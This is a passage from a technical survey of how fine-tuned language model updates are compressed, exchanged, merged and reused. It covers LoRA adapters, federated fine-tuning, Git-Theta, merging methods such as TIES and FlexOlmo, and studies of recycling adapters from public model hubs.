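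The difference from the base model is much larger after a complete training run than after a single step. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which RL changed 5% to 30% of a model's weights between more widely spaced checkpoints. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, recording the positions and new 16-bit values would take about 1 GB at 5% and 5.4 GB at 30%, before any compression of the values. A project with small per-step patches therefore can't assume that it will be able to publish the finished model in a small file.

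### Federated fine-tuning with LoRA

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In Federated Averaging, the method DiLoCo developed from, a server sends the current model to the participants, often called clients. Each client trains it for a few steps on its own data and returns the update, and the server computes a weighted average of the updates.

With LoRA, clients download the frozen base model once. After that, the server sends only the matrices B and A in each round, and each client returns its trained versions. Averaging the clients' B matrices and A matrices separately only approximates the average of their products BA.

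The payload is the size of the adapter. These are the costs for one client that trains Llama 3.1 8B for 100 rounds, with 16-bit numbers and an upload speed of 20 megabits per second:

| | Full fine-tuning | Rank-16 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Upload per round | 16.06 GB | 84 MB |
| Time per upload | 1 hour 47 minutes | 34 seconds |
| Upload over 100 rounds | 1.6 TB | 8.4 GB |
| Total upload time | 7.4 days | 56 minutes |

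The client downloads as much as it uploads. Over 100 rounds, its LoRA uploads and downloads total 16.8 GB, slightly more than the one-time download of the base model. With 20 clients, the server sends and receives a total of 336 GB.

Clients could further reduce the payload from 84 to 44 MB by freezing A and training only B. Sending 4-bit numbers would cut the original payload to 21 MB, although DiLoCo's evidence for 4-bit updates comes from training complete models.

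These savings in traffic do not measure the quality of the trained model. Clients in federated learning often have very different data, so their adapters can drift further apart between rounds than DiLoCo's copies do. More frequent exchanges would limit the drift but increase traffic again.

### A LoRA payload compared with a PULSE patch

An adapter for a 7-billion-weight model is about as large as a PULSE patch. The following comparison for Qwen2.5-7B is calculated from file sizes, not measured in an experiment. It assumes that the recipient already has the base model and that LoRAs use 16-bit numbers.

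| | Rank-1 LoRA | Rank-16 LoRA | PULSE patch | Complete checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronization | 5 MB | 80 MB | 140 MB | 14 GB |
| 100 synchronizations | 0.5 GB | 8 GB | 14 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Catching up after missing all 100 | 5 MB | 80 MB | 14 GB | 14 GB |

At rank 16, the LoRA payload is a little more than half the size of the patch, and at rank 32 it would be slightly larger. Nearly all of a LoRA's entries change at every step, so a trainer can't shrink the payload by sending only the changed entries. Hu, Zhao and colleagues therefore send LoRA weights whole.

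LoRA files and PULSE patches differ more in how contributors catch up after missing updates. A LoRA file contains everything that training has changed since the base model, so someone who missed 99 versions needs only the latest file. A PULSE patch contains only the latest change, so it isn't enough on its own to catch up. Adapters are therefore more convenient for contributors who leave and rejoin during training.

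PULSE lets the trainer change any weight in the model and sends the inference workers the exact result. But its savings are best established for RL, where even a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in several tests. For such tasks, a LoRA could cut the traffic by another factor of 28. PULSE is more useful when a project has a reason to train the full model with RL, such as a plan to keep training the same weights through many stages.

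## Building one model from many contributed patches

Adapters and compressed deltas make changes to a model small enough to exchange easily, but contributors who want one shared model must also combine their changes. *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (Raffel, 2021) sets out what a community would need to do this. Raffel published a shorter version of the proposal in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023.

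### Five needs

Developers usually release a pretrained model and leave it unchanged until a better one replaces it. Raffel contrasts this with Python, which a scattered community has improved for decades. Python would lack Unicode, sets and thousands of bug fixes if it had never changed after its first release. He argues that a community could improve models the same way if it had five things programmers already have.

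| Need | In open-source software | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap updates | A patch contains only the changed lines | Train few parameters, compress the change or replace one module |
| Merging | Version control combines changes that people made in parallel | Average the parameters or combine them in another way |
| Testing | Automated tests check each proposed change | Measure the model's performance on many tasks |
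| Versioning | Version numbers warn users when an update may break their programs | Version numbers warn users when performance on supported tasks may drop |
| Modularity | Programs reuse packages that other people wrote | Add a module for a new language or for looking up facts |

Small adapter files make updates easier to send and old versions easier to store, but they don't merge contributions and hardly make them easier to test. Raffel proposed measuring a model on dozens of tasks after each change, and warned that this could take too much computation if the model needs fine-tuning for every task. Testing TinyLoRA's 26-byte update requires running the same 7-billion-weight model as testing a complete checkpoint. The 2023 article adds that a software test checks whether a program is correct, whereas a model can only be acceptable for some purpose. Maintainers must therefore decide what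 the model is for before they can test a contribution.

Raffel illustrated the proposal with an invented language model, CLAMP. A university with little computing power trains a basic version, and two other organisations train it further at the same time. The maintainers merge both updates and release version 1.0.1. Later they reject a method for shrinking the model because it lowers the score on English by non-native speakers, a test that another group had contributed. A module for other languages becomes version 1.1.0. Version 2.0.0 is a new model with a better design, which the maintainers train from scratch with a charitable donation, so the project still needs a computing cluster and a donor as well as small updates.

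### Git-Theta

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Git-Theta*, turned part of the proposal into software, with Raffel as a co-author. Git-Theta extends Git, the version control system that most programmers use. People who keep large files in Git usually add an extension called Git LFS, which stores a complete new copy of a file whenever any part of it changes. Git-Theta instead divides a checkpoint into parameter groups, such as individual weight matrices, and handles each group separately:

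1. It computes a short fingerprint of the group and compares it with the fingerprint of the previous version. The fingerprint ignores tiny differences, because two computers can round the same calculation differently.
2. If the group hasn't changed, Git-Theta stores only a reference to the earlier copy.
3. If the group has changed, it stores the change in a form that suits the training method. This can be all the new values, the positions and values of a few changed entries, the LoRA matrices B and A, or the vectors of an (IA)³ adapter.
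4. When someone opens a version, Git-Theta finds the last complete copy of each group and applies the later updates to it.

When two people have changed the same parameter group, Git-Theta shows a menu. The user can keep either person's values, average them, or return to the last version they had in common.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the software on T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They first trained it with LoRA on CB, a small language-understanding dataset, then split the history into two branches. They fine-tuned the full model on the RTE dataset in one branch and the ANLI dataset in the other. They averaged the two results, then removed some vocabulary entries that the model no longer needed. The table shows how much new data each version added.

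| Version | Git LFS | Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB |
| LoRA training on CB | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Full fine-tuning on RTE | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Full fine-tuning on ANLI | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB |
| Average of the two branches | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Vocabulary entries removed | 11.4 GB | 0.001 GB or less |
| Total | 68.4 GB | 41.5 GB |

Git-Theta used 39% less space than Git LFS. (The paper's Git LFS total of 57.0 GB covers only five of the six versions.) More than four-fifths of the saving came from the LoRA version and the removal of vocabulary entries. Versions that changed every weight barely shrank, and the average of two fully fine-tuned models took up as much space as either one.

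Git-Theta also took longer to save files. The LoRA version took five and a half minutes longer than with Git LFS, but its smaller file would cut upload time by about 15 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The RTE version took 11 minutes longer and would cut upload time by only about one minute. Git-Theta therefore saves time overall when contributors make small updates, which Kandpal and colleagues expect to be more common in a real project than in their test.

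Few people seem to have adopted git-theta. Ecosyste.ms' *git-theta* showed 131 downloads in one month in spring 2024, when the latest release was a year old. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / r-three / git-theta issue stats* listed no new issues and one proposed code change in the year to mid-2025, so development had almost stopped. Researchers have continued to work on the problem. For example, *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for storing and testing families of related models.

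Hugging Face provides some of the same functions. Each repository on its hub has a version history, and outsiders can propose changes. But developers interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) said that such hubs mainly distribute finished models. One said that the hub still lacked the features a group needs to build a model together.

### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

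The simplest way to merge two fine-tuned models is to average each weight. This only makes sense if the models have the same structure, and it works best if both started from the same base. In terms of task vectors, the average of n models is

W_merged = W_base + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

where τᵢ is the change that contributor i made. If only one of ten contributors changed a weight, averaging keeps a tenth of that change.

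Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced along with task vectors, replaces the division by n with an adjustable factor λ:

W_merged = W_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

A maintainer tries several values of λ on validation data and keeps the best. At λ = 1, every change keeps its full strength, but conflicting changes can still cancel each other out, and many changes in the same direction can push a weight too far.

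TIES, a 2023 method that Raffel helped develop, tries to reduce these conflicts in three steps:

1. Keep the largest entries of each task vector and set the rest to zero, as ComPEFT does.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the sum decides whether the weight should go up or down.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, and ignore zeros and changes with the opposite sign.

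The merged change can then be multiplied by λ, as in task arithmetic. In the following example, two contributors change four weights (in thousandths), and TIES keeps the two largest entries from each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor A | 8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Contributor B | 1 | 6 | −10 | −1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 9 | 5 | −6 | 0 |
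| TIES, λ = 1 | 8 | 6 | −10 | 0 |

For weights 1 and 2, TIES preserves the large changes that averaging weakens. For weight 3, it applies all of B's change and discards A's. If A's contribution depended on that weight, the merged model may lose what it gained from A. The calculation would not reveal this loss, so the maintainer has to test for it.

Matena and Raffel proposed weighting the average by how much each parameter affects a model's output. If a parameter is 1.0 in one model and 2.0 in another, but matters three times as much to the first model's output, the merged value is 1.25. Contributors must then supply an importance score for every parameter they changed, which roughly doubles the size of an uncompressed contribution.

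All of these methods work best when fine-tuning has changed the models only slightly. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate 7-billion-weight models for different skills and averaged their weights. The merged model scored 36.9 across seven kinds of tests, compared with 31.3 for the model they started from. When the training also included a long stage on specialised text, the merged model scored only 6.5. Compression would not have prevented this, because the models' weights had become too different.

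### Why averaging LoRA matrices can fail

Averaging two LoRAs' B matrices and A matrices separately can give a very different result from averaging the weight changes they produce, which are the products BA. For example, when B and A are single numbers, one adapter might have B = 1 and A = 1, and the other B = −1 and A = −1. Both add 1 to the weight, because 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the average change is 1. But the B values average to 0 and so do the A values, so the merged adapter adds 0 × 0 = 0 to the weight.

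The general formula shows where the error comes from:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The correct average of two adapters is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the A and B matrices separately halves the weight of each contributor's own product and adds two products that pair one person's B with the other's A, combinations that nobody trained. With ten adapters, each person's own product has a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10.

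A complete sign flip is an extreme case, but many different pairs of B and A give the same product, such as when B is doubled and A is halved. Adapters that start from the same random A are more likely to stay compatible than public adapters, which usually start from different values.

There are several ways around the problem:

- **Average the products.** A maintainer can compute sBA for each adapter, average the results and add them to the base model. This is exact, but the result is as large as a complete checkpoint.
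- **Stack the matrices.** Placing the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of each other, with the right scaling, gives the exact average as one larger LoRA. In the example, B becomes (0.5, −0.5) and A becomes a column of 1 and −1, so BA = 1. But the ranks add up. Ten rank-16 adapters become one rank-160 adapter, which takes up as much space as all ten.
- **Reduce the rank again.** Singular value decomposition can cut the averaged product back to rank 16. The file is small, but the result is only approximate unless the adapters have a lot in common.
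- **Share a frozen A.** If every contributor uses the same A and trains only B, averaging the B matrices gives the exact average change. Contributors must agree on A beforehand, and each adapter has less freedom to learn.

Git-Theta users could run into the same problem. According to Git-Theta's documentation, a contributor can store B and A as separate parameter groups or let the software apply them to the weight matrix. In the first case, choosing "average" from the merge menu would average B and A separately. In the second, it should correctly average the complete weight matrices, but the merged version would need a full copy of each matrix.

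### Separate modules and a router

Contributors can avoid averaging by keeping their additions as separate modules. A router, usually a very small network, then selects the modules to use for each piece of text.

Branch-Train-Merge (2022) was an early version of this approach. Researchers copied one language model, trained each copy on a different kind of text, and averaged either the copies' weights or their predictions. Averaging predictions leaves every copy intact, but the user has to run several complete models. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX, 2024) turns the copies' feed-forward networks into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and averages the other layers. It then trains the combined model on everyone's data, which isn't possible if contributors have to keep their data private.

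Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need to share data. The Allen Institute for AI, which led the project, first trained a public model with 7 billion weights. Each contributor then follows the same steps:

1. Copy the public model's feed-forward networks and place the copies beside the originals as a second expert.
2. Freeze everything except the new expert and its entry in the router.
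3. Train on private data, so that the new expert learns to work alongside the public one.
4. Send the expert and its router entry to the maintainers, who add them to the combined model.

The router entry is a list of numbers that initially represents the average content of the contributor's documents. For each token, the router compares the model's internal numbers with every entry and picks the experts whose entries match best. Removing a contribution means deleting its expert and its entry.

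The researchers simulated contributors with mathematics, programming and educational texts. The table gives average scores on eight groups of tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single contributor (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Plain average of the weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, averaging predictions | 43.4 |
| BTX | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data, same computing | 46.3 |
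| One model trained on all the data, twice the computing | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat every other way of combining the contributions and came close to a model trained on all the data at once. BTX was at a disadvantage because its final training could use only public data in this test. Training each expert alongside the public one was essential, because without it FlexOlmo's score fell to 38.8 even before any extra router training.

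Each expert module has 4.33 billion weights and takes up 8.7 GB at 16 bits per weight, about as much as 50 typical adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. The complete model with seven contributors has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced six FlexOlmo experts with smaller, low-rank versions. The researchers subtracted the public expert from each contributed one and used singular value decomposition to approximate the difference. They chose each rank based on scores on nine multiple-choice tests.

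| Module | Rank | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any original FlexOlmo expert | – | 8.7 GB |
| Mathematics | 2,048 | 5.9 GB |
| Creative writing | 128 | 370 MB |
| Programming | 64 | 190 MB |
| Academic papers | 8 | 23 MB |
| News | 1 | 3 MB |

The whole model shrank from 33.3 to 10.8 billion weights, and its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2. But that average covers six groups of tests that exclude the mathematics and programming sets on which FlexOlmo's experts had helped most. A rank-1 news expert barely differs from the public expert, so part of the improvement may come from undoing harmful changes, as with ComPEFT's MMLU scores. The mathematics expert still needed almost 6 GB and lost some performance.

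Morrison and colleagues extended FlexOlmo to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Their method, BAR, adds experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. Freezing all shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with them frozen and 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and write tokens. BAR therefore lets contributors change some shared layers, then averages them. Contributors must send these layers too, so a contribution can be almost as large as a complete model.

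BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 46.7 for BTX. One model retrained on all the new skills scored 47.8, or 50.5 if the researchers also repeated the earlier stage on specialised text. Maintainers could also update one skill at a time. Replacing the programming expert with a newer one raised the programming score by 16.5 points and changed the other scores by less than 2. This is close to the modular updates Raffel had in mind, but adding new skills lowered the conversation score from 48.9 in the starting model to 38.7. And if the maintainers improve the starting model, every contributor must train a new expert.

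Complete models can also serve as modules. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained copies of one base model on code, science and fiction, then trained a router to combine their predictions. The combination had 6.5% to 7.7% lower loss than the best single copy, while averaging the copies' weights gave 3.4% higher loss. But every copy must run for every token, so a model with 20 contributors takes about 20 times as much compute to run. A single model of the original size, trained on all the data, did almost as well as the combination.

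Kumaresan also reports that LoRAs are unsuitable as modules, but the evidence is weak. The LoRAs made the model worse even on the text they were trained on, by 1.5% at rank 8 and 20% at rank 64. Since a model with an untrained LoRA behaves the same as its base, these results suggest a problem with the training settings, such as the learning rate.

In all these projects, someone decides in advance what each module is for. *EMO* (2026) instead trains a mixture-of-experts model from the start so that all words in a document use the same small pool of experts. Groups of experts then specialise without anyone labelling the data. This could make a base model easier to extend, but one team still has to train it.

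### Was the cost of exchange the obstacle?

The best argument that file size has discouraged people from building models together comes from open-source software. Many contributions to it are tiny, and people make them because sending a few lines of code takes almost no effort. If fixing one small fault in Llama 3.1 8B means uploading 16 GB, which takes almost two hours on a home connection, most people won't bother. To examine 500 proposed changes, maintainers would have to download 8 TB of complete checkpoints, which takes more than a week at 100 megabits per second. The same number of typical adapters would take two hours. Kandpal and colleagues also argue that tools which treat a checkpoint as one large file can't merge contributions or show what changed. They consider this a major reason why people almost never build models together.

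Collaboration on shared models is still rare, even though exchanging adapters has required little storage or bandwidth since 2021. Ye and Zhou compared 1.4 million software repositories on GitHub with a similar number of model repositories on Hugging Face. The median software repository had 24 saved changes, and the median model repository had two. Among people who saved changes to models published by organisations, only 1.1% were neither members of the organisation nor Hugging Face staff. An earlier study found that outsiders made 56.7% of the changes in company-owned software projects.

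These numbers exaggerate the difference somewhat. The GitHub repositories had a median of 16 stars, while the models averaged less than one like, so the software sample probably contained more established projects. The two figures for outsiders are also not directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts changes. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

People build on each other's models, but they usually publish the result as a separate variant. By 2023, the Hugging Face Hub had more than 10,000 variants of BERT. These variants may be useful for new tasks, but they don't improve the original model.

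The ten developers Ye and Zhou interviewed gave several reasons for this. One worked at a company that had invested over $500 million in a year, 70% of it in computing, and said that individuals can't afford to take part. Others mentioned private training data, results that nobody can reproduce exactly, and competition between companies. They also pointed out that a team can't divide a model's layers among different groups the way it divides up a program. Some blamed poor version control. Their answer supports Raffel's wider proposal, but not the claim that file size was the main problem.

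Testing also becomes harder as contributions accumulate, even if none are malicious. A hundred patches that each pass their tests form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might conflict after merging. Programmers face this problem too, but changes to unrelated parts of a program usually don't affect each other, whereas two LoRAs on the same base model often change the same matrices.

Small adapters alone cannot fully show whether Raffel's idea works, because contributors still lack reliable ways to merge and test them. The record since 2021 does show that small files were not enough, and Raffel's later work reflects this. In their 2023 presentation, *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, Kandpal and Raffel added that people without large resources need to be able to train and run large models.

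FlexOlmo provides a rough comparison of training and upload times. Training the public model took 512 accelerators three days, or about 37,000 accelerator-hours. Each contributor trained on a twentieth as much text, which would take one accelerator about 77 days, assuming the same accelerator time per token. Uploading the finished expert at 20 megabits per second takes about an hour.

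## Whether publicly shared adapters help with new tasks

Contributors rarely merge their work into one shared model, but they do upload separate adapters to model hubs. Someone with a new task might find a suitable one there, or combine several, instead of training a new one. This has worked better with adapters that researchers trained for their own experiments than with adapters from a public hub.

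### Combining adapters with LoraHub

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, imagined a marketplace where people share or sell LoRAs and software combines them for new tasks. They trained adapters on nearly 200 language tasks for FLAN-T5-large, a small language model. Given five examples of a new task, their method works as follows:

1. Pick 20 adapters at random and give each one a coefficient, starting at zero.
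2. Multiply the adapters by their coefficients, then add up the B matrices and the A matrices separately to form a single adapter.
3. Measure the loss on the five examples, plus a small penalty for large coefficients.
4. Try other coefficients, up to 40 times, and keep the best.

Only 20 numbers change, so a search program can find good values by trial and error. This takes less than a minute on one accelerator and uses about 5 GB of memory, compared with 34 GB for training a LoRA.

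The researchers tested LoraHub on the 27 tasks of Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language problems.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 27.0 |
| The single adapter with the lowest loss on the five examples | 31.7 |
| LoraHub | 34.7 |
| The five examples in the prompt | 37.3 |
| A new LoRA trained on the five examples | 37.7 |
| Full fine-tuning on the five examples | 42.1 |

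LoraHub performed almost as well as putting the examples in the prompt, and its prompts were less than a fifth as long, which saves computation if someone runs the task thousands of times. In another test, the researchers added an adapter trained on the target dataset to the collection, and LoraHub gave it the largest coefficient, so the method can identify a highly relevant adapter.

A new LoRA trained on the same five examples did better than LoraHub's combined adapter, even though the adapters in the collection all had the same format and came from carefully chosen tasks. Three of the 27 tasks account for about 70% of LoraHub's total gain. Two of these have multiple-choice questions, and the original model scored zero on them, although guessing should get some answers right. It was probably writing its answers in the wrong form, and the combined adapter may mainly have corrected that.

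### A test with 958 uploaded adapters

To test whether publicly shared adapters help with new tasks, Liu and colleagues used their collection of user-made LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. They had 958 after removing broken files, unusual formats and adapters without a licence. The adapters' ranks ran from 4 to 512. More than half of the contributors supplied only one adapter, while one supplied 99.

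The researchers chose 62 target tasks, including science questions, mathematics, and sorting customer complaints from other tweets. Each task came with 100 examples, 80 for training and 20 for validation. For comparison, they trained a new LoRA on the same examples. Earlier studies often left out this comparison, although anyone with enough examples to tune a merge can also train an adapter on them.

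Their best merging method tests all 958 adapters on the 100 examples and picks the 30 that score highest. It then uses ordinary training to learn a separate coefficient for each adapter in each weight matrix. With 30 adapters and seven matrices in each of 32 layers, there are about 6,700 coefficients. The table shows average accuracy on the 62 tasks, with and without the new LoRA in the merge.

| Method | Uploaded adapters only | With the new LoRA |
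|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 30 random adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| Plain average of all 958 | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| TIES, 30 random adapters | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| LoraHub, 30 random adapters | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| Best merging method, 30 selected adapters | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Same method, adapters replaced with random numbers | – | 67.2% |

The model scored 46.7% with a prompt alone and 65.7% with the new LoRA alone. Uploaded adapters can improve the model a lot if their coefficients fit the task, but training a new LoRA on the same examples works slightly better. Adding the 30 best uploaded adapters to the new LoRA raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

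This small gain may not come from anything the uploaded adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the adapters with random ones of similar size, kept the new LoRA intact and repeated the procedure. Accuracy was 67.2%, 0.3 points lower than with the real adapters. Choosing the uploaded adapters at random also worked about as well as choosing the best ones, as long as the merge included the new LoRA.

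### Why random numbers might help

The researchers suggest that merging acts as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A LoRA with millions of parameters can easily learn accidental details of 80 examples, and mixing it with other matrices may weaken those details.

They tested this by training the new LoRA with common forms of regularization, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter. None of the seven settings they tried scored above 65.9%, so merging with random matrices does something that these techniques don't. The regularization explanation is plausible but unproven.

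There are other possible explanations. The method also tunes the strength of the new LoRA in each matrix, which could improve the result even if the other adapters contribute nothing. As with TinyLoRA, the coefficients can also store information about the task, even if the matrices they multiply contain no useful knowledge.

The learned coefficients are consistent with the uploaded adapters contributing little. When the new LoRA was available, it received a much larger coefficient than any of the others. Without it, the coefficients were nearly equal, and the uploaded adapter with the best test score did not receive a notably larger one.

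### Adapters for closely related tasks

Adapters do help with new tasks if they were trained on similar ones. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the LoRAs they had trained for the 62 tasks, merging each task's own LoRA with the best-scoring LoRAs from the other tasks. This consistently worked better than merging with uploaded adapters.

They then removed the most helpful 5, 10, 15 and 20 LoRAs from the pool. Accuracy fell each time, until it was almost the same as with random numbers. The benefit therefore came from a few closely related adapters, and less similar ones could not replace them. Some of the 62 tasks have very close relatives, such as the six that are the same test of logical inference in different languages. A user of a public hub can't count on finding such a close match, even among nearly 1,000 adapters.

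The main result also held for a second model, Qwen3-4B, with 1,956 uploaded adapters. Accuracy was 57.8% with a prompt alone, 66.8% with a new LoRA and 68.1% with the best merge. Random adapters again did about as well as selected ones when the merge included the new LoRA.

Uploaded adapters were more useful when the researchers had only ten examples per task, and in this experiment they did better than random adapters. A new LoRA for Llama averaged 54.6%, and LoraHub reached 58.7% by combining it with uploaded adapters. Public adapters may therefore help people who have too few examples to train a good adapter of their own. However, the paper lists the untrained model's score as 57.8% in this experiment and 46.7% in the main one. The 57.8% figure is probably a copying error, since it is also the score for Qwen. If it is correct, LoraHub beat the untrained model by only 0.9 percentage points.

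Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results with 100 examples. The hub may contain useful adapters that current selection methods miss, or uploaded adapters may generally be incompatible with a new LoRA because contributors used different data and training settings. Most uploads come with too little information to tell which explanation is right. Better selection methods would be worthwhile if the hub does contain useful adapters, but fixing incompatibility would require contributors to agree on how they train.

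### The cost of trying every adapter

Testing 958 adapters on 100 examples each takes 95,800 evaluations. The new LoRA in this study has rank 64 and trains for 400 steps. If each step uses eight examples, and training on an example takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, the training is equivalent to 9,600 evaluations. Testing every adapter would then take about ten times as much computation as training a new one. One table in the paper lists 100 training steps instead of 400, which would make the ratio about 40. The ratio also depends on the batch size, and it would be higher for tasks that require long answers.

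Testing the adapters also requires downloading them, which is unnecessary for training a new LoRA. At the typical size of 168 MB, 958 adapters take up 161 GB, ten times as much as the base model, and take 3.6 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. The real total size is probably about twice as large, because the average rank in this collection is 37.

A search program can save computation by dropping bad candidates early. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) describes a search that first tests every model on the same few questions and keeps the best 100. It then repeatedly drops the weaker half and tests the rest on more questions. With an average of 50 questions per model, the search usually found one of the few best models among several hundred.

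With an average of ten questions per model, a search of 958 adapters would take 9,580 evaluations, about as many as the estimate for training one LoRA. But the search gave worse results at this budget than at the larger one. Among Llama models, it typically found the fifteenth-best model, which scored 72.5%, compared with 71.3% for the best official version. The search also tested the last candidates on up to 120 questions, or 600 at the larger budget. Someone with only 100 labelled examples can't run that search, and someone with 600 could use them to train a better LoRA.

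Searching makes more sense if many people can use the results. A hub could test its adapters once on common tasks and publish the scores. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system along these lines. It finds the best adapter for each of a set of known tasks in advance, using a similar elimination process that cuts the computation needed for testing by more than half. When a user asks a question, the system compares the question with examples of the known tasks and blends the adapters for the closest ones.

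Uploaded adapters looked more useful in this study. On 48 language tasks, a collection of more than 1,500 adapters from the Hugging Face Hub performed competitively with 48 adapters that the researchers had trained for exactly those tasks. However, the tasks come from a well-known public collection, so the hub may already have contained adapters for some of them or for similar tasks. The result shows that software can find good adapters in a large, messy collection, but it does not show that the collection covers unusual tasks.

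### Searching by weights

If a program could tell what an adapter does from its weights, nobody would have to run the adapter on test questions. One difficulty is that many pairs of B and A represent the same change to a model. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) solve this in *W2T* by applying singular value decomposition to BA, which gives the same components for every such pair. They then train a neural network to predict an adapter's properties from these components.

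The network predicted adapters' accuracy on a science test with an average error of 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also used it to find adapters trained for the same task. It scored an average of 65.7, where 100 is a perfect ranking, compared with 35.7 for comparing the weights directly. Its scores ranged from 99.1 on a harder science test to 25.0 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where direct comparison worked better. The researchers made all the adapters in these experiments themselves, so the method might do worse on public adapters, which vary much more in rank and training settings.

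An adapter from the right field also won't necessarily help. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tests whether a bank of 120 adapters, each trained on one document, helps with 30 other documents. The adapter with the most similar weights came from the right subject area in 26 of 30 cases, compared with an expected 5 for a random choice. The table shows how well the model then answered questions with the document provided and filled in missing facts from memory.

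| Adapter | Questions with the document | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 42.2% |
| Most similar weights | 72.6% | 43.5% |
| Most similar text | 75.7% | 41.4% |
| Random | 75.0% | 41.5% |

Almost any adapter improved the answers when the model could read the document, but none clearly helped it recall facts. The adapters probably taught a general skill, such as how to take an answer from a text, for which a random choice was good enough. Liu and colleagues found something similar on 20 of their tasks. When the merge didn't include a new LoRA, adapters chosen by the similarity of their weights improved accuracy by 16.2 points, and randomly chosen ones improved it by 16.1.

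Other selection methods require information that contributors rarely provide. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), for example, requires a set of typical texts for every adapter. It selects adapters for each question by comparing their effects on the model with stored profiles.

### Good models that few people download

Some of the best models on the hub are hard to find. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 public models from four families, including 818 adapters. They looked for "hidden gems", models outside the most downloaded 1% that beat every model in that 1%. They found one in each family for all five types of test and for overall performance. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best mathematics model scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the best popular one.

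The mathematics improvement is too large to be luck, but the model appears to be Nvidia's own fine-tuned version of Llama, so it shows little about what volunteers can achieve with small adapters. Some of the other improvements were only one or two points, which could be luck because the researchers picked the best of several hundred models using about 500 questions per test.

Most uploads were much worse than the best ones. A randomly chosen model from the Llama family averaged 60.1%, 11 points below the best official version. A user who picks an adapter without testing it is therefore likely to make the model worse at general tasks, although the adapter might still work well for its intended purpose.

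Better descriptions would make useful models easier to find. Of the 24 hidden gems, 19 had no information about their performance, and a text search could have found only two. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that searching for "peacock" on Hugging Face found fewer than 100 models, although tens of thousands of public models have learned to recognise peacocks by training on ImageNet, a popular image collection. The paper proposes a map of public models that records what each can do and which models it was derived from.

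These results don't contradict the recycling study. Mathematics and programming are popular subjects, so many people have trained models for them, often on far more than 100 examples. Someone who needs a model for either subject may well find one that is better than the official model. Someone who wants to sort an unusual kind of document is less likely to find a suitable model and would probably do better to train a new adapter.

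### What download counts can tell us

Downloads show which adapters attract interest, but the available figures differ widely on how concentrated downloads are. In Kliukovkin's census, the top 1% of adapters received 30% of the downloads and the top 10% received 51%. He also cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories from the developers of ServerlessLoRA, a serving system, in which the top 10% received 94.2%.

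The two figures do not show that downloads became less concentrated. The census counts downloads over 30 days, and only for adapters that have readable configuration files and are built on one of seven popular base models. The snapshot covers a much larger set of repositories. If many of those are for obscure base models or contain unusable files, they may have almost no downloads, which would raise the top 10%'s share of downloads.

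Neither figure measures how useful the adapters are. An adapter that sorts one company's support requests might save its author hours every week and never attract another user. An adapter may be popular only because it came out early or has a well-known author. Software can also inflate the download count by downloading the same file each time a server starts.

Low download counts could mean that an adapter is bad, that it serves a narrow purpose or that nobody can find it. The hidden gems are examples of the last case. To measure how useful an adapter is to others, a hub would need data on whether people kept using it after trying it, and whether it did better than one they could have trained themselves.

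## Costs that smaller files do not remove

A small adapter file still works properly only with the base model it was made for. Compression also does little to reduce the work of finding out what the adapter does, whether it contains private data and who may use it.

### When the base model changes

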